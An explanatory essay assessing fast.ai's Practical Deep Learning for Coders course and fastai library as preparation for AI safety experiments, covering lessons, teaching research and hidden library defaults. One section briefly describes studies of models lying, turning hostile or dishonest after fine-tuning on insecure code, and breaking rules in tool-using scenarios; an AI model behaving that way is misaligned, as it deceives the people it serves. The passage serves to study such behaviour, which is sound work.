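# fast.ai's Practical Deep Learning for Coders as preparation for AI safety research

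## What the course is and what safety experiments demand

Practical Deep Learning for Coders is a free video course on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks on examples. Jeremy Howard teaches it for fast.ai, the organisation he and Rachel Thomas founded in 2016. Howard had earlier topped the rankings of Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, two years running, and then became its president and chief scientist. The course has two parts. In part 1 (2022), learners train models for images, text, tables and recommendations, and they see a complete working model in the first lesson. In part 2 (2022-23), they rebuild the tools of part 1 from plain Python and end with an image generator like Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures.

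AI safety, the study of how AI systems come to cause harm and how to prevent it, is not among the course's stated aims. But much safety research consists of experiments that involve training, altering and measuring neural networks. The course is an obvious candidate for programmers who want to do this work, because it is free and requires little mathematics. How well it prepares them depends on how closely its contents match what the experiments require.

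On the course's home page, *Practical Deep Learning*, fast.ai asks for only a year of coding experience, preferably in Python, and a high school mathematics course. Howard teaches the necessary calculus and linear algebra along the way. Learners run the code in notebooks (documents that mix text with executable code) on free online services, so they need no special hardware. Part 2 requires more. In its *Part 2 overview*, fast.ai addresses "a reasonably confident deep learning practitioner" and counts anyone who has finished part 1 as ready. It also describes this level as being competitive in Kaggle competitions. Eight lessons of about ninety minutes each seem unlikely to bring a beginner that far without a lot of practice in between. On the page for lesson 9, *Stable Diffusion*, fast.ai warns that much of what follows would normally appear only in postgraduate programmes.

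### Editions from 2016 to 2026

Howard and Thomas have remade the course several times. The 2018 edition opened with *1—Recognizing cats and dogs*, a lesson in which learners set up their own deep learning server before training an image classifier. The *Getting started* page for the 2019 edition still listed a GPU, the graphics processor that does the heavy arithmetic, among its requirements. fast.ai also released a more advanced sequel that year, Deep Learning from the Foundations. Howard (2022) recalled in *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion* that the sequel began with matrix multiplication and worked up to the main applications of fastai, the organisation's own Python library. In 2020 Howard and Sylvain Gugger published a book, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, and fast.ai issued a matching edition of the course. PyTorch is a library that handles arrays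 of numbers and computes gradients; fastai is built on PyTorch and needs fewer lines of code.

The current part 1 dates from July 2022. *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022* (Howard, 2022) calls it a complete rewrite. It makes more use of outside tools, especially those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software to run them. The first lessons of part 2 went online in October 2022, and the full set, more than thirty hours long, was released on 4 April 2023 (Howard, 2023, *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion*).

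Nothing newer on deep learning seems to have followed part 2. In *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, published in November, Howard (2024) announced that fast.ai was joining Answer.AI, a research and development company he had co-founded. He wrote that fast.ai had released no new course "in over two years", which fits part 2's first lessons better than its full release, nineteen months before the post. He also announced How To Solve It With Code, which teaches programming alongside an AI system and does not replace either part of the deep learning course. In July 2026 the home page still offered the 2022 recordings and labelled part 2 "New!".

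The transcript *Lesson 25* records Howard telling viewers at the start of the final lesson that they had one piece of Stable Diffusion left to build, CLIP, which links text to images. He said the next part of the course would cover CLIP and language processing, but the home page lists no such part. For safety experimenters, this is the most important gap in the course's history, because most of the models that safety researchers now study are language models.

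### A model with three weights

Suppose a programmer wants to separate spam from ordinary email. A *model* is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. This one takes two inputs, the number of links in an email (x₁) and the number of exclamation marks (x₂), and computes:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

score = v × h

A score near 1 means spam and a score near 0 means ordinary mail. The *weights* are w₁, w₂ and v, the numbers that training can change. They start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in this example. An email with two links and one exclamation mark then gives h = 0.4 and a score of 0.2. The email is spam, so the correct score is 1. The *loss* measures the error. If we use the squared difference, the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

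The *gradient* is how quickly the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. Here it is −1.6 for w₁, −0.8 for w₂ and −0.64 for v. All three are negative, so slightly larger weights would reduce the loss. The programmer subtracts a tenth of its gradient from each weight, using a learning rate of 0.1, which gives 0.26, 0.28 and 0.564. The same email now scores about 0.45, and the loss falls to about 0.30. A *training loop* repeats this cycle of prediction, loss, gradient and weight update over thousands of emails, usually a small batch at a time.

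The number h is an *activation*. It depends on the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training stops. With the starting weights, h is 0.4 for the email above and 0.2 for one with no links and a single exclamation mark. Without the step max(0, …), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, the network would reduce to one straight-line formula however many layers it had. *Fine-tuning* means running the training loop again from weights that have already been trained. If the programmer had a good email model and three hundred labelled text messages, they would start from the email model's weights instead of random ones.

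Learners meet this arithmetic early, in Lesson 3, *Neural net foundations*, which comes with a spreadsheet of Titanic passengers. According to a student's notes, *FastAI Lesson 3*, the learner uses the spreadsheet to train a linear model by hand and then extends the model to a network that adds two ReLUs together.

A language model uses the same cycle on a far larger scale. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every possible next token. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Large language models have billions of weights, and each of their layers produces thousands of activations for every token.

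### The lessons

The table follows Howard's launch post for part 1 and fast.ai's lesson pages and overview for part 2. Two learners' notes fill gaps in fast.ai's pages. Nathan Wailes's *Fast.ai* supplies the missing titles, and *FastAI C22 Part2* supplies the contents of lessons 12 and 14.

| Lesson | Title | What learners do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Getting started | Train and use an image classifier |
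| 2 | Deployment | Collect a dataset, train on it, put the model on the web |
| 3 | Neural net foundations | Work through gradient descent, matrix products and ReLU |
| 4 | Natural language | Adapt a pretrained text model to match similar phrases in patents |
| 5 | From-scratch model | Write a small network and its training loop |
| 6 | Random forests | Combine many decision trees and use them to interpret a table |
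| 7 | Collaborative filtering | Predict missing ratings; learn embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for items |
| 8 | Convolutions | Look inside image networks, which slide small filters across a picture |
| Bonus | Data ethics | Study cases of harm |
| 9 | Stable Diffusion | Generate images with a ready-made library; learn the system's parts |
| 10 | Diving Deeper | Assemble the generator from its parts; start miniai, the learners' own framework |
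| 11 | Matrix multiplication | Read a research paper; speed up a plain-Python calculation |
| 12 | Mean shift clustering | Practise array code on a grouping algorithm |
| 13 | Backpropagation & MLP | Derive gradients with the chain rule |
| 14 | Backpropagation | Rebuild PyTorch's modules, optimisers and data loaders |
| 15 | Autoencoders | Compress and reconstruct images; write a first simple trainer |
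| 16 | The Learner framework | Build a flexible trainer; record activations during training |
| 17 | Initialization/normalization | Choose starting weights and rescale activations |
| 18 | Accelerated SGD & ResNets | Implement faster weight updates and deeper image networks |
| 19 | DDPM and Dropout | Train a network to predict the noise in an image |
| 20 | Mixed Precision | Train faster with less precise numbers |
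| 21 | DDIM | Generate images in fewer steps; measure their quality; track experiments |
| 22 | Karras et al (2022) | Implement the design from one research paper |
| 23 | Super-resolution | Build a network that sharpens images |
| 24 | Attention & transformers | Add attention, the core of language models, to the image generator |
| 25 | Latent diffusion | Run the generator on compressed images; generate birdsong |

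Howard's launch post promises nine lessons and then describes eight. The bonus lesson presumably makes up the number.

The course deals mostly with images. In part 1, only lesson 4 is devoted to text. Part 2 focuses on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, only in lesson 24, *Attention & transformers*, where it is used for image generation. Other lessons teach material that applies to any kind of data. For example, in lesson 16, *The Learner framework*, students attach hooks, functions that read a layer's activations as the model runs, and use them to find out why training has gone wrong.

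### What the course teaches about harm

Thomas recorded the bonus lesson, *Data ethics*, in 2020 for the previous edition. She teaches it mainly through case studies, and the accompanying reading includes tools for detecting bias, a proposal for documenting datasets, and an account of the consequences of pre-trial detention. The same year she released a separate, full course on disinformation, bias and fairness, ethical foundations, practical tools, privacy and surveillance, the Silicon Valley ecosystem, and algorithmic colonialism (Thomas, 2020, *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course, is essential for all working in tech*). The harms the course covers come largely from how companies and governments collect data and use models.

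Neither fast.ai's lesson descriptions nor its long topic list for part 2 includes alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend), deceptive behaviour by models, or tests for dangerous capabilities. Outside the course, Howard argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably backfire by concentrating power, and he favoured openness and broad consultation.

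### Three experiments on language models

Safety experiments vary a great deal, but three designs typical of 2025 and 2026 cover most of the practical skills involved.

The first design uses a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a chat model's activations differ when it is told to answer honestly and when it is told to lie. The researcher writes several hundred questions, runs each under both instructions, and saves the activations of one middle layer at the last token of the answer. The probe, often just a weighted sum of those activations, is trained to output "honest" or "lying". It may score well by detecting something other than lying, such as a word that occurs only in the lying prompts. So the researcher tests it on subjects and situations absent from its training data, and compares it with a classifier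 that sees only the text.

In a fine-tuning experiment, the researcher changes a model's weights and looks for effects beyond the training task. She might take a chat model that normally refuses harmful requests, fine-tune it on a few thousand examples of code with hidden security flaws, and then ask it questions unrelated to code. If its answers turn hostile or dishonest, the narrow training has had a broad effect. That conclusion needs a control, the same model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on secure code, because the change might otherwise come from fine-tuning of any kind.

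A behavioural evaluation does not change the model's weights. The experimenter gives the model a task and some tools, such as an email account, and sets up the scenario so that breaking a rule would make the task easier. She runs the scenario many times with varied wording and counts the violations. A second model often grades the runs, and people check a sample of its grades. Chance affects these counts more than newcomers tend to expect. Ten violations in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 17%, so another model with fifteen violations in 100 runs is not clearly worse.

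| Experiment | Handling the model | Setting up the comparison | Measuring the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Load an open transformer; pick the layer and token; save activations with hooks | Write labelled pairs without giveaway words; hold back whole subjects; add a text-only baseline | Train a small classifier; count false alarms as well as hits |
| Fine-tuning | Format conversations as training data; set the learning rate; fit the job into GPU memory | Build a matched control dataset; repeat with different random seeds | Sample answers before and after; grade them; check that ordinary abilities survive |
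| Behavioural evaluation | Run a model with tools in an isolated environment | Vary the wording; include a version without the temptation | Grade transcripts; check the grader against people; compute margins of error |

As of late 2026, AI coding assistants can draft much of the code for handling the model. In his 2024 post, Howard wrote that people with such help build an application in fifteen minutes, but many get stuck when they need to change it or fix a bug. Bugs in an experiment can be harder to notice than bugs in an application, which usually cause visible failures. For example, a probe that reads activations at the wrong token still returns an accuracy figure, so the experimenter has to know enough about the network to suspect that the figure is wrong.

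## Teaching working models before theory

Howard opens part 1 with a model that his students cannot yet explain. According to the timed transcript of lesson 1, *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, he asks a little over a minute in whether a computer can recognise a bird in a photo. By 7:20 he has trained a classifier and used it on a picture. He starts explaining why he teaches in this order only at 15:40.

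In *top-down teaching*, learners start from a complete working model, and the teacher explains its parts afterwards. Howard (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2019*, contrasted this with bottom-up teaching, which begins with theory and reaches applications later. He called his approach unusual and said it takes teachers more work to develop.

The model in lesson 1 distinguishes photos of birds from photos of forests. According to the summary on the *Lesson 1* page, learners download 200 images of each kind and remove the broken files. They hold some images back as a validation set to estimate how well the model will do on new photos. Then they use fastai to fine-tune ResNet-18, a network that can already recognise many kinds of object.

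Howard spreads the explanations over many hours. Later in lesson 1, he gives a rough account of weights and loss, but he leaves the mathematics until lesson 3 and the training loop until lesson 5. The bird classifier uses convolutions, which he reaches about 45 minutes into *Lesson 8*, the last of part 1. Learners do not build a ResNet themselves until lesson 18, well into part 2, whereas in the 2019 edition they built one by the end of the introductory course.

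Top-down teaching differs from project-based learning, in which learners study what their project requires. fast.ai does encourage projects, and the homework for lesson 1 is to make something interesting out of the bird notebook. But Howard sets the order of topics, and it stays the same whatever the learner builds. The course also differs from unguided discovery, in which learners find a solution for themselves, because Howard shows them one that works. The later lessons explain why it works, but a learner who stops after lesson 1 may never find out, much like someone who follows a recipe.

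### Baseball and sheet music

fast.ai's founders credit the idea largely to David Perkins, a professor of education at Harvard. Hough (2009), in *Let the Games Begin*, describes how he came to it while writing his book *Making Learning Whole*. As a child Perkins was not especially good at baseball, but he knew from the beginning what a hit or a miss was worth and how the scoring worked. He could see how the parts fitted together. He thought that schools could teach other subjects in the same way, by letting pupils play a simplified version of the "whole game" early on.

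The other source is *A Mathematician's Lament*, an essay by Paul Lockhart, who left university mathematics to teach in schools. Thomas (2022) retells its central image in *There’s no such thing as not a math person*. It is an imagined world where children may not sing or play an instrument until they are adults, after a decade or two of copying out sheet music. Lockhart complains that schools teach mathematics this way and save the interesting parts until most pupils have given up. Thomas adds that each year of mathematics builds so closely on the one before that a single bad year can ruin those that follow.

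fast.ai still publishes this view, and not only about technical subjects. *I Don’t Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child* (2026) objects to breaking education into granular skills, and complains that under the most popular American language curriculums children of about eight to twelve go a whole year without reading a complete novel.

These analogies do not show that people learn deep learning better this way. In his 2019 post, Howard said that Perkins's research at Harvard had shown that the approach helps students a lot, but he didn't cite a study or report a result. The baseball analogy also has a weakness that matters for research. A child who misses the ball knows it immediately, but a learner whose model has picked up the wrong pattern may see high accuracy and move on.

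Even if the analogies are sound, Howard's case also depends on three premises: that context makes theory easier to learn, that early success keeps people going, and that learners pick up the missing theory later.

### Learning from a finished example

The best-known attack on learning by doing is Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's 2006 review, *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. The review starts from the limits of working memory. People can hold perhaps four to seven new items in mind at once, and can probably work on only two or three. A novice who searches for a solution uses this capacity on the search, and may solve the problem but learn almost nothing. Experts can manage because they draw on long-term memory. The review concludes that practising a discipline is a poor way for beginners to learn it.

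Kirschner and colleagues' main experimental evidence is the *worked-example effect*. Sweller and Graham Cooper found in 1985 that algebra students learned more from studying solved problems than from solving equivalent ones themselves. Other researchers have repeated the result with many kinds of learners and materials. Kirschner and colleagues report only the direction of these results and leave an extensive review of the studies outside their paper's scope, so it is hard to tell from the paper how large an advantage to expect.

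They also discuss medical schools that teach through patient cases. A 1993 meta-analysis by Mark Albanese and Susan Mitchell found that students at these schools scored higher on clinical performance and lower on basic science exams, and ordered more unnecessary tests. Another review from the same year did not find the clinical advantage. If the pattern is real, it suggests that top-down teaching may improve practical skill at the expense of theory.

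In a 2007 reply, Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Duncan and Clark Chinn objected that problem-based and inquiry teaching usually include a lot of structured help, so "minimal guidance" does not describe them. The objection seems fair, but it leaves open how much help beginners need. A computing educator writing for Communications of the ACM found the 2006 paper's conclusion unintuitive, since it seemed obvious that people learn to program by programming, but still thought the evidence against common teaching practice was strong.

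The 2006 criticism mostly doesn't apply to Howard's first lesson. He gives learners a full solution and talks them through it, which is closer to a worked example than to discovery learning. But a worked example in algebra shows every step, while most of the bird classifier's steps happen inside library functions. Learners therefore see much more of how to use fastai than of how a network learns. Kirschner and colleagues also note that worked examples stop helping when they overload the learner. In about ninety minutes, lesson 1 goes from the bird classifier to labelling every pixel of a picture, making predictions from tables, and recommending films.

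Worked examples become less useful as people learn more, and eventually they hinder learning. In a 1999 experiment by Juhani Tuovinen and Sweller, beginners did worse with free exploration than with worked examples, while learners who knew more did equally well with both. fast.ai's learners are hard to place in either group because they have experience with code but none with neural networks. A sensible course for them would start with many demonstrations and ask for more independent work later. Parts 1 and 2 roughly follow that pattern.

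### Trying the problem before the lesson

Newer research on *productive failure* seems to favour fast.ai, because this method also puts the problem before the theory. Students attempt a problem they do not yet know how to solve, usually fail, and then receive instruction. A 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur, reported in the news article *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. In each, one group tried the problem first and the other had instruction first.

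| Outcome or group | Average effect (Hedges' g) | Which order did better |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding concepts and applying them to new problems | 0.36 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51) | Problem first |
| Carrying out procedures | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) | No clear difference |
| Pupils in grades 2 to 5 | −0.09 | Instruction first, slightly |

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.36 means the average student in the problem-first group scored higher than about 64% of the other group. That is a useful gain from mostly changing the order of activities.

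There are reasons for caution about the size of this effect. The search started from articles that cite a handful of papers on productive failure, all written or co-written by Kapur. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons concerned mathematics or physics. The authors also estimate a "true" effect of 0.87 after allowing for publication bias, but such corrections normally make an effect smaller, and this one uses only the statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure. *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction*, related work from ETH Zurich, points out that implementations also vary a great deal.

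Even at face value, the result does not support lesson 1. The students in these studies struggled with a problem before anyone showed them the answer. Howard shows the answer first and his learners do the homework afterwards, which is closer to the instruction-first condition that did worse. In the more successful studies, teachers also tended to build the lesson on the students' own attempts, which is impossible in a recording. The evidence better supports trying a project, getting stuck, and then watching the lesson that explains what went wrong. Anyone taking the course could do this by pausing a video before Howard gives his solution to try the problem first.

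The meta-analysis found one exception for general skills, such as changing only one factor at a time in an experiment, where instruction first did slightly better. In a 2004 study by David Klahr and Milena Nigam, far more children learned this same skill from direct instruction than from discovery. Kirschner and colleagues rely heavily on that study. Adults may differ from children, but it would be unwise to assume that people learn to design controlled experiments just by training a lot of models.

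These studies give some support to the premise that context helps, but all of it is indirect. None of them compares teaching a working neural network before weeks of theory with teaching the same material in the opposite order.

### Early success and the people who leave

Many learners say early success kept them going. On fast.ai's *Testimonials* page, Christopher Kelly, a chief executive, writes that he had failed many times to learn deep learning, but within two weeks of starting the course he ranked in the top half of three Kaggle competitions. Robin Kraft, a product manager at a satellite company, found it "very empowering" to start training a model within minutes.

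Enjoying a course is weak evidence of learning from it, though. Kirschner and colleagues cite Clark's 1982 finding that weaker students who chose the less guided version of a course tended to like it, even though they learned less.

fast.ai also points to what its alumni have achieved. Its home page, *Practical Deep Learning*, lists jobs at Google Brain, OpenAI and Tesla, papers at leading conferences, and gold medals in machine learning competitions. Isaac Dimitrovsky won an international contest to score joint damage in X-rays after taking part 1. These successes show that people can take the course and go on to do serious work. The medals are better evidence than praise, because competitions score predictions on data that entrants have not seen. They do not test whether the winner can explain the model.

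But fast.ai selects these cases from a very large number of learners. Suppose 100,000 people take the course, and one in a thousand would have found a job at a leading AI company anyway. Even if the course taught them nothing, fast.ai could truthfully name a hundred such alumni. Many of the people it quotes also had relevant experience already. Dimitrovsky had been "playing around" with machine learning for a couple of years. The dozen people who praise the course on the testimonials page include a data scientist, a senior data engineer and an assistant professor who teaches machine learning.

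Other course providers have the same problem. In *Student Completion Rates and Real World Preparedness*, a student asked 365 Data Science for completion and job placement rates. The company replied that it could not share representative figures because it usually hears only from successful students. Universities can have a similar problem. ETH Zurich offered students voluntary productive-failure exercises before key lectures, and about 60% took part. Their success rate was 20 percent higher than the historical average of 55%, according to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser*. The exercises may have helped, but students who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better than average without them.

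fast.ai does not seem to have published completion rates, which would help show whether early success keeps people going. It reports more than six million video views, but these include views by people who stopped after ten minutes. When *The Economist* put the number of students at over 100,000, a reply in the fast.ai forum thread *in The Economist!* said the forum had about 18,000 users. Howard surveyed one class partway through and concluded in *Post-lesson 2 survey results* that the pace was about right. But the survey could not reach people who had already left, and the results he reports concern pace and comfort rather than what students had learned.

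No independent study seems to have tested learners before and after the course. A useful study would randomly assign programmers to the top-down course or to a theory-first course of the same length, count everyone who started, including those who dropped out, and ask both groups to explain a model's unexpected result.

### Theory that comes later

The third premise depends on the second because learners must reach the later lessons to learn the theory in them. A learner who stops after lesson 4 can fine-tune image and text models without having written a training loop. Continuing takes a lot of work, and in 2019 Howard told learners to plan about ten hours of assignments for each two-hour lesson.

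Bottom-up learners can get stuck as well. One participant in the survey thread recalled studying algebraic topology, an advanced branch of mathematics, and always ending up back in the first chapters of a set theory book. Someone who insists on understanding everything before training a model may never train one. As a compromise, Skycak's *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education* suggests planning the overall route from the top down but learning the individual steps from the bottom up. For a safety experimenter, this might mean choosing an experiment first and then studying, in the proper order, the calculations it depends on.

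According to *teaching the whole game*, a learner's note on Perkins and the course, students with a working model go back for the theory because they need it to train a better one. That was more convincing in 2022. Today an AI coding assistant can often improve a model's score without its user learning anything about gradients, so students have less practical need to study them. Howard is well aware of the general danger of working without understanding, and Tim Scarfe introduces him in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* as "a huge advocate for actually understanding". But the main recordings of the course predate these assistants, so learners now have to supply for themselves much of the discipline to study the theory.

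### A cow in the bird detector

The bird classifier shows what can go wrong when someone gets a result and cannot explain it. According to a learner's notes, *Practical Deep Learnings For Coders* (2023), it identifies birds with 100% accuracy. Another learner reported in the forum thread *Lesson 1 official topic* that the model classified a picture of a cow as probably a bird.

Both results make sense once one knows how the output works. The network computes one score for "bird" and one for "forest", and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

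P(bird) = e^(bird score) / (e^(bird score) + e^(forest score))

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the cow scores −1 for bird and −4 for forest. The probability of "bird" is then about 95%, because the model cannot answer "neither". This problem could not show up in the validation set, which also contained only birds and forests. The 100% correctly measured how well the model tells birds from forests, but it would be wrong to report it as the accuracy of a bird detector.

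The learner who tried the cow worked out that a cow resembles a bird more than a forest, then spent a few hours trying to train a model to tell birds from everything else and found that this was not trivial. Someone without that understanding could have run the same code, seen the same 100%, and had no reason to try a cow.

A safety experimenter can make the same mistake with a probe that sorts a chat model's answers into "honest" and "lying". If the model guesses wrong, the probe still assigns one of its two labels, and it may assign "lying" with high confidence. A perfect score on a validation set of honest answers and deliberate lies would not reveal this error. An experimenter who knows how the probe turns activations into a label would test it on guesses, jokes and honest errors before calling it a lie detector.

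## What the fastai library does on the learner's behalf

Two short lines in the lesson 1 notebook, *Is it a bird?*, create the bird classifier and train it:

```
learn = vision_learner(dls, resnet18, metrics=error_rate)
learn.fine_tune(3)
```

Here `dls` holds the photos. The second line trains the network for four *epochs*, or passes through the training photos, although a newcomer would probably expect three, all at a single learning rate. The library keeps most of the network fixed during the first epoch and then trains different layers at different rates.

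### The layers of the library

*fastai: A Layered API for Deep Learning* (Howard and Gugger, 2020) describes a library with three layers. The top layer has ready-made functions for images, text, tables and recommendations. It also has DataBlock, a template in which the user specifies where the data comes from and how to split, label and process it. The middle layer includes Learner, which combines a model, its data, a loss function and an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). The bottom layer has basic tools, such as one that picks the right code for each type of data, so that the same command can display a photo or a row of a table. All three layers are built on PyTorch.

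Callbacks are probably the most useful part of the middle layer for experiments. A callback is a function that the training loop runs at a fixed point, for example just after computing the loss. In fastai, it can change the values it reads, skip a batch or stop training. In early versions of the library, Howard and Gugger edited the training loop for every new technique until it became unwieldy. With callbacks, they could even train two competing networks, one generating images and the other scoring them, without changing the loop. Callbacks make it easy to add or remove one technique while keeping the rest of the code the same.

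Users can also adopt fastai gradually. In one example, Howard and Gugger take PyTorch's official program for recognising handwritten digits, delete 30 lines of training and testing code, and replace its four-line loop with three lines of fastai. The network remains ordinary PyTorch.

fastai's developers argue that good defaults prevent mistakes, such as forgetting to set aside a validation set. This argument is strong in the case of beginners, who are more likely to leave out a step than to choose bad settings for it.

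### Preparing the photos

The notebook's code specifies most of the data preparation. It holds back a random 20% of the photos for validation, with a fixed seed to make the split repeatable. It labels each photo by its folder name and squeezes it into a square of 192 by 192 pixels. fastai then shuffles the training photos and groups them into batches, normally of 64.

The script does not use *augmentation*, the random flipping, rotating or warping of training images to give the model more variety. Learners have to add it themselves, and a reply in *Lesson 1 official topic* explains how.

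fastai normalises images without any mention of it in the script. ResNet-18 comes with weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photos, and the weights work best with inputs on the same scale as in that training. The `vision_learner` function therefore rescales new photos with ImageNet's average and standard deviation for each colour. For red these are 0.485 and 0.229, according to the settings that a user printed in the forum thread *How to Use other Pretrained Models not included in fastai/torchvision*. A red value of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes (0.6 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 0.50. According to the *Vision learner* page of fastai's documentation, the step is automatic so that users never forget it.

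### Replacing the output layers

The original ResNet-18 produces scores for 1,000 categories, but the bird classifier needs only two. `vision_learner` cuts the network at its final pooling layer, which summarises each feature over the whole picture. It keeps the layers before the cut, called the *body*, and attaches new output layers with random weights, called the *head*.

The head is larger than a learner might expect for this task. The body computes 512 features at each position in the picture, and the head takes the average and the maximum of each feature across all positions, which gives 1,024 numbers. One linear layer reduces these to 512, a ReLU follows, and a second linear layer turns the 512 into two scores. Before each linear layer, batch normalisation rescales the activations and, during training, dropout sets some of them to zero at random.

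Including its normalisation layers, this head has about 528,000 new weights, whereas a single layer from 512 averages to two scores would need about a thousand. A learner can therefore train half a million randomly initialised weights on a few hundred photos without choosing to.

fastai also chooses the loss. For categories it uses cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives a bird photo a 95% probability of "bird", the loss is about 0.05. At 5%, it is about 3. The default optimiser is Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates according to its recent gradients.

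### Four epochs and three learning rates

fastai divides a ResNet into three groups of layers. A participant in the forum thread *A walk with fastai2* traces the division in the source code: the body's earlier layers, its later layers, and the new head. With the default values filled in, `fine_tune(3)` amounts to this:

```
learn.freeze()
learn.fit_one_cycle(1, [0.0002, 0.0002, 0.002], pct_start=0.99)
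learn.unfreeze()
learn.fit_one_cycle(3, [0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001], pct_start=0.3, div=5)
```

*Hyperparam schedule*, part of fastai's documentation, gives a base learning rate of 0.002 and one frozen epoch. In that epoch, the head gets the full base rate and the other groups get a tenth of it, according to documentation quoted in a reply in *When to use sliced learning rates for frozen models*. The lower rate has almost no effect on those groups because most of their weights are frozen. Training only the head at first makes sense because its random weights produce large errors that could otherwise damage the pretrained layers.

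The function then halves the base rate to 0.001 and unfreezes the body. For the first group, it divides the new rate by 100, as shown in the source code quoted in *Base_lr vs lr_max*. fastai spaces the groups' learning rates by equal ratios, so the middle group gets 0.0001. The early layers get the lowest rate because they detect edges and colours, which are useful for almost any picture.

These are only the peak rates. Under the *one-cycle* schedule, the learning rate rises to a peak and then falls almost to zero. If p is the fraction of the rise completed so far:

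rate = start + (peak − start) × (1 − cos πp) / 2

The starting rate is the peak divided by `div`, which is 25 in the frozen epoch and 5 afterwards.

| Layer group | Frozen epoch: start → peak | Next three epochs: start → peak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier body layers | 0.000008 → 0.0002 (batch normalisation only) | 0.000002 → 0.00001 |
| Later body layers | 0.000008 → 0.0002 (batch normalisation only) | 0.00002 → 0.0001 |
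| New head | 0.00008 → 0.002 | 0.0002 → 0.001 |

In the unfrozen stage, the learning rates peak 30% of the way through the three epochs, just before the first one ends. Halfway through the rise, the head's learning rate is 0.0006. Each rate ends at a hundred-thousandth of its peak. Adam's momentum, which controls how much past gradients affect the next update, moves in the opposite direction to the learning rates.

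At these rates, fine-tuning barely changes the early pretrained layers. With 320 training photos in batches of 64, the three unfrozen epochs make 15 updates. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, so a weight in the early layers moves by at most about 0.00015 in total. Most of the classifier's ability comes from its earlier training on ImageNet, although the learner has technically fine-tuned the whole network.

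fastai can also suggest a learning rate. Its learning rate finder runs a short mock training in which the rate rises from 0.0000001 towards 10, and plots the loss. The library has four rules for reading the plot. In the documentation's small test model, their suggestions range from about 0.009 to 0.158, a seventeenfold difference. The finder may help a learner to avoid a hopeless value, but its suggestion still needs testing.

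### Comparisons that a default can spoil

A default can ruin a comparison between two models even if it works well for training one. Suppose a researcher suspects that a bird classifier relies on the sky behind the birds, and she invents a loss function to discourage this. She trains the standard model with `fine_tune(3)`, but trains the model with the new loss using `fit_one_cycle(3)` because she wants to control the schedule herself.

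`vision_learner` freezes the body of any pretrained model when it creates the learner, as bdsaglam shows in a blog post that quotes the source code. `fine_tune` later unfreezes the body, but `fit_one_cycle` does not. The standard model, trained with `fine_tune`, therefore gets four epochs, three of them with every layer training. The new model, trained with `fit_one_cycle`, gets three epochs in which little besides the head can change. If the new model relies less on the sky, the cause may be the frozen body rather than the new loss function. Printing the number of trainable weights after each run would expose the problem, because `fine_tune` leaves the body unfrozen.

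A hidden default can also make a result look more robust than it is. Suppose the researcher runs her experiment three times, each time setting a different learning rate in `vision_learner` and then calling `fine_tune(3)`. `fine_tune` has its own default of 0.002, which overrides her setting, according to a reply in the thread *Is their a difference if you set the learning rate*. All three runs therefore use the same rates, and she might report that her finding does not depend on the learning rate when she has never varied it. The user who asked the question in that thread had displayed the function's signature in the notebook, which shows the default.

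fastai can also apply augmentation without the learner asking for it. The bird script is set to squeeze photos into a square. Without that setting, fastai crops them instead, at a random position for training photos and in the centre for validation photos. A researcher who removed the setting and compared training "with and without augmentation" would have some augmentation in both runs.

Batch normalisation causes a less obvious problem. Howard and Gugger found that different ways of handling these layers often changed the error rate by as much as 300%. Never freezing them worked best, so fastai keeps training them and updating their running averages of the activations even when the rest of the body is frozen. This usually helps accuracy, but two models with the "same" frozen body can then produce different activations for the same photo, and a probe trained on one could give misleading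 results on the other. The documentation page *Various callbacks to customize training behavior* describes a callback for users who need the bodies to match exactly. Most language models avoid this particular problem because their normalisation layers keep no running averages.

Two people running identical code may start from different models if they have different versions of TorchVision, the library that supplies the pretrained networks. *Vision learner* lists 80.9% accuracy for the default ResNet-50 in newer versions and 76.1% for the older weights. If two colleagues get different results, they should compare their software versions before looking for a deeper cause.

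### Maintenance and use

fastai is still under maintenance. In their package listing, Howard and Gugger (2026), in *fastai 2.8.7*, record three releases in 2023, five in 2024 and eight in 2025. Version 2.8.12 followed on 9 September 2026. Much of the recent work keeps the library compatible with new versions of PyTorch. The release notes collected in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fastai* include support for PyTorch 2.4, 2.5 and 2.8, and NewReleases lists support for 2.9 together with two bug fixes. This suits a course recorded in 2022, because learners can still run its code on current software. Outside services can still break it, and the bird notebook needed a change when the search engine DuckDuckGo altered the way programs request images.

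The number of researchers who use fastai is harder to establish. In 2020, Howard and Gugger wrote that it was already widely used in research, industry and teaching. By autumn 2026, people and automated systems were downloading it about 283,000 times a month, according to pepy.tech's *fastai* page. Version 1.0.61, from May 2020, accounted for nearly 18% of downloads over the previous quarter, probably because old projects reinstall it automatically. The figures also do not separate research from coursework.

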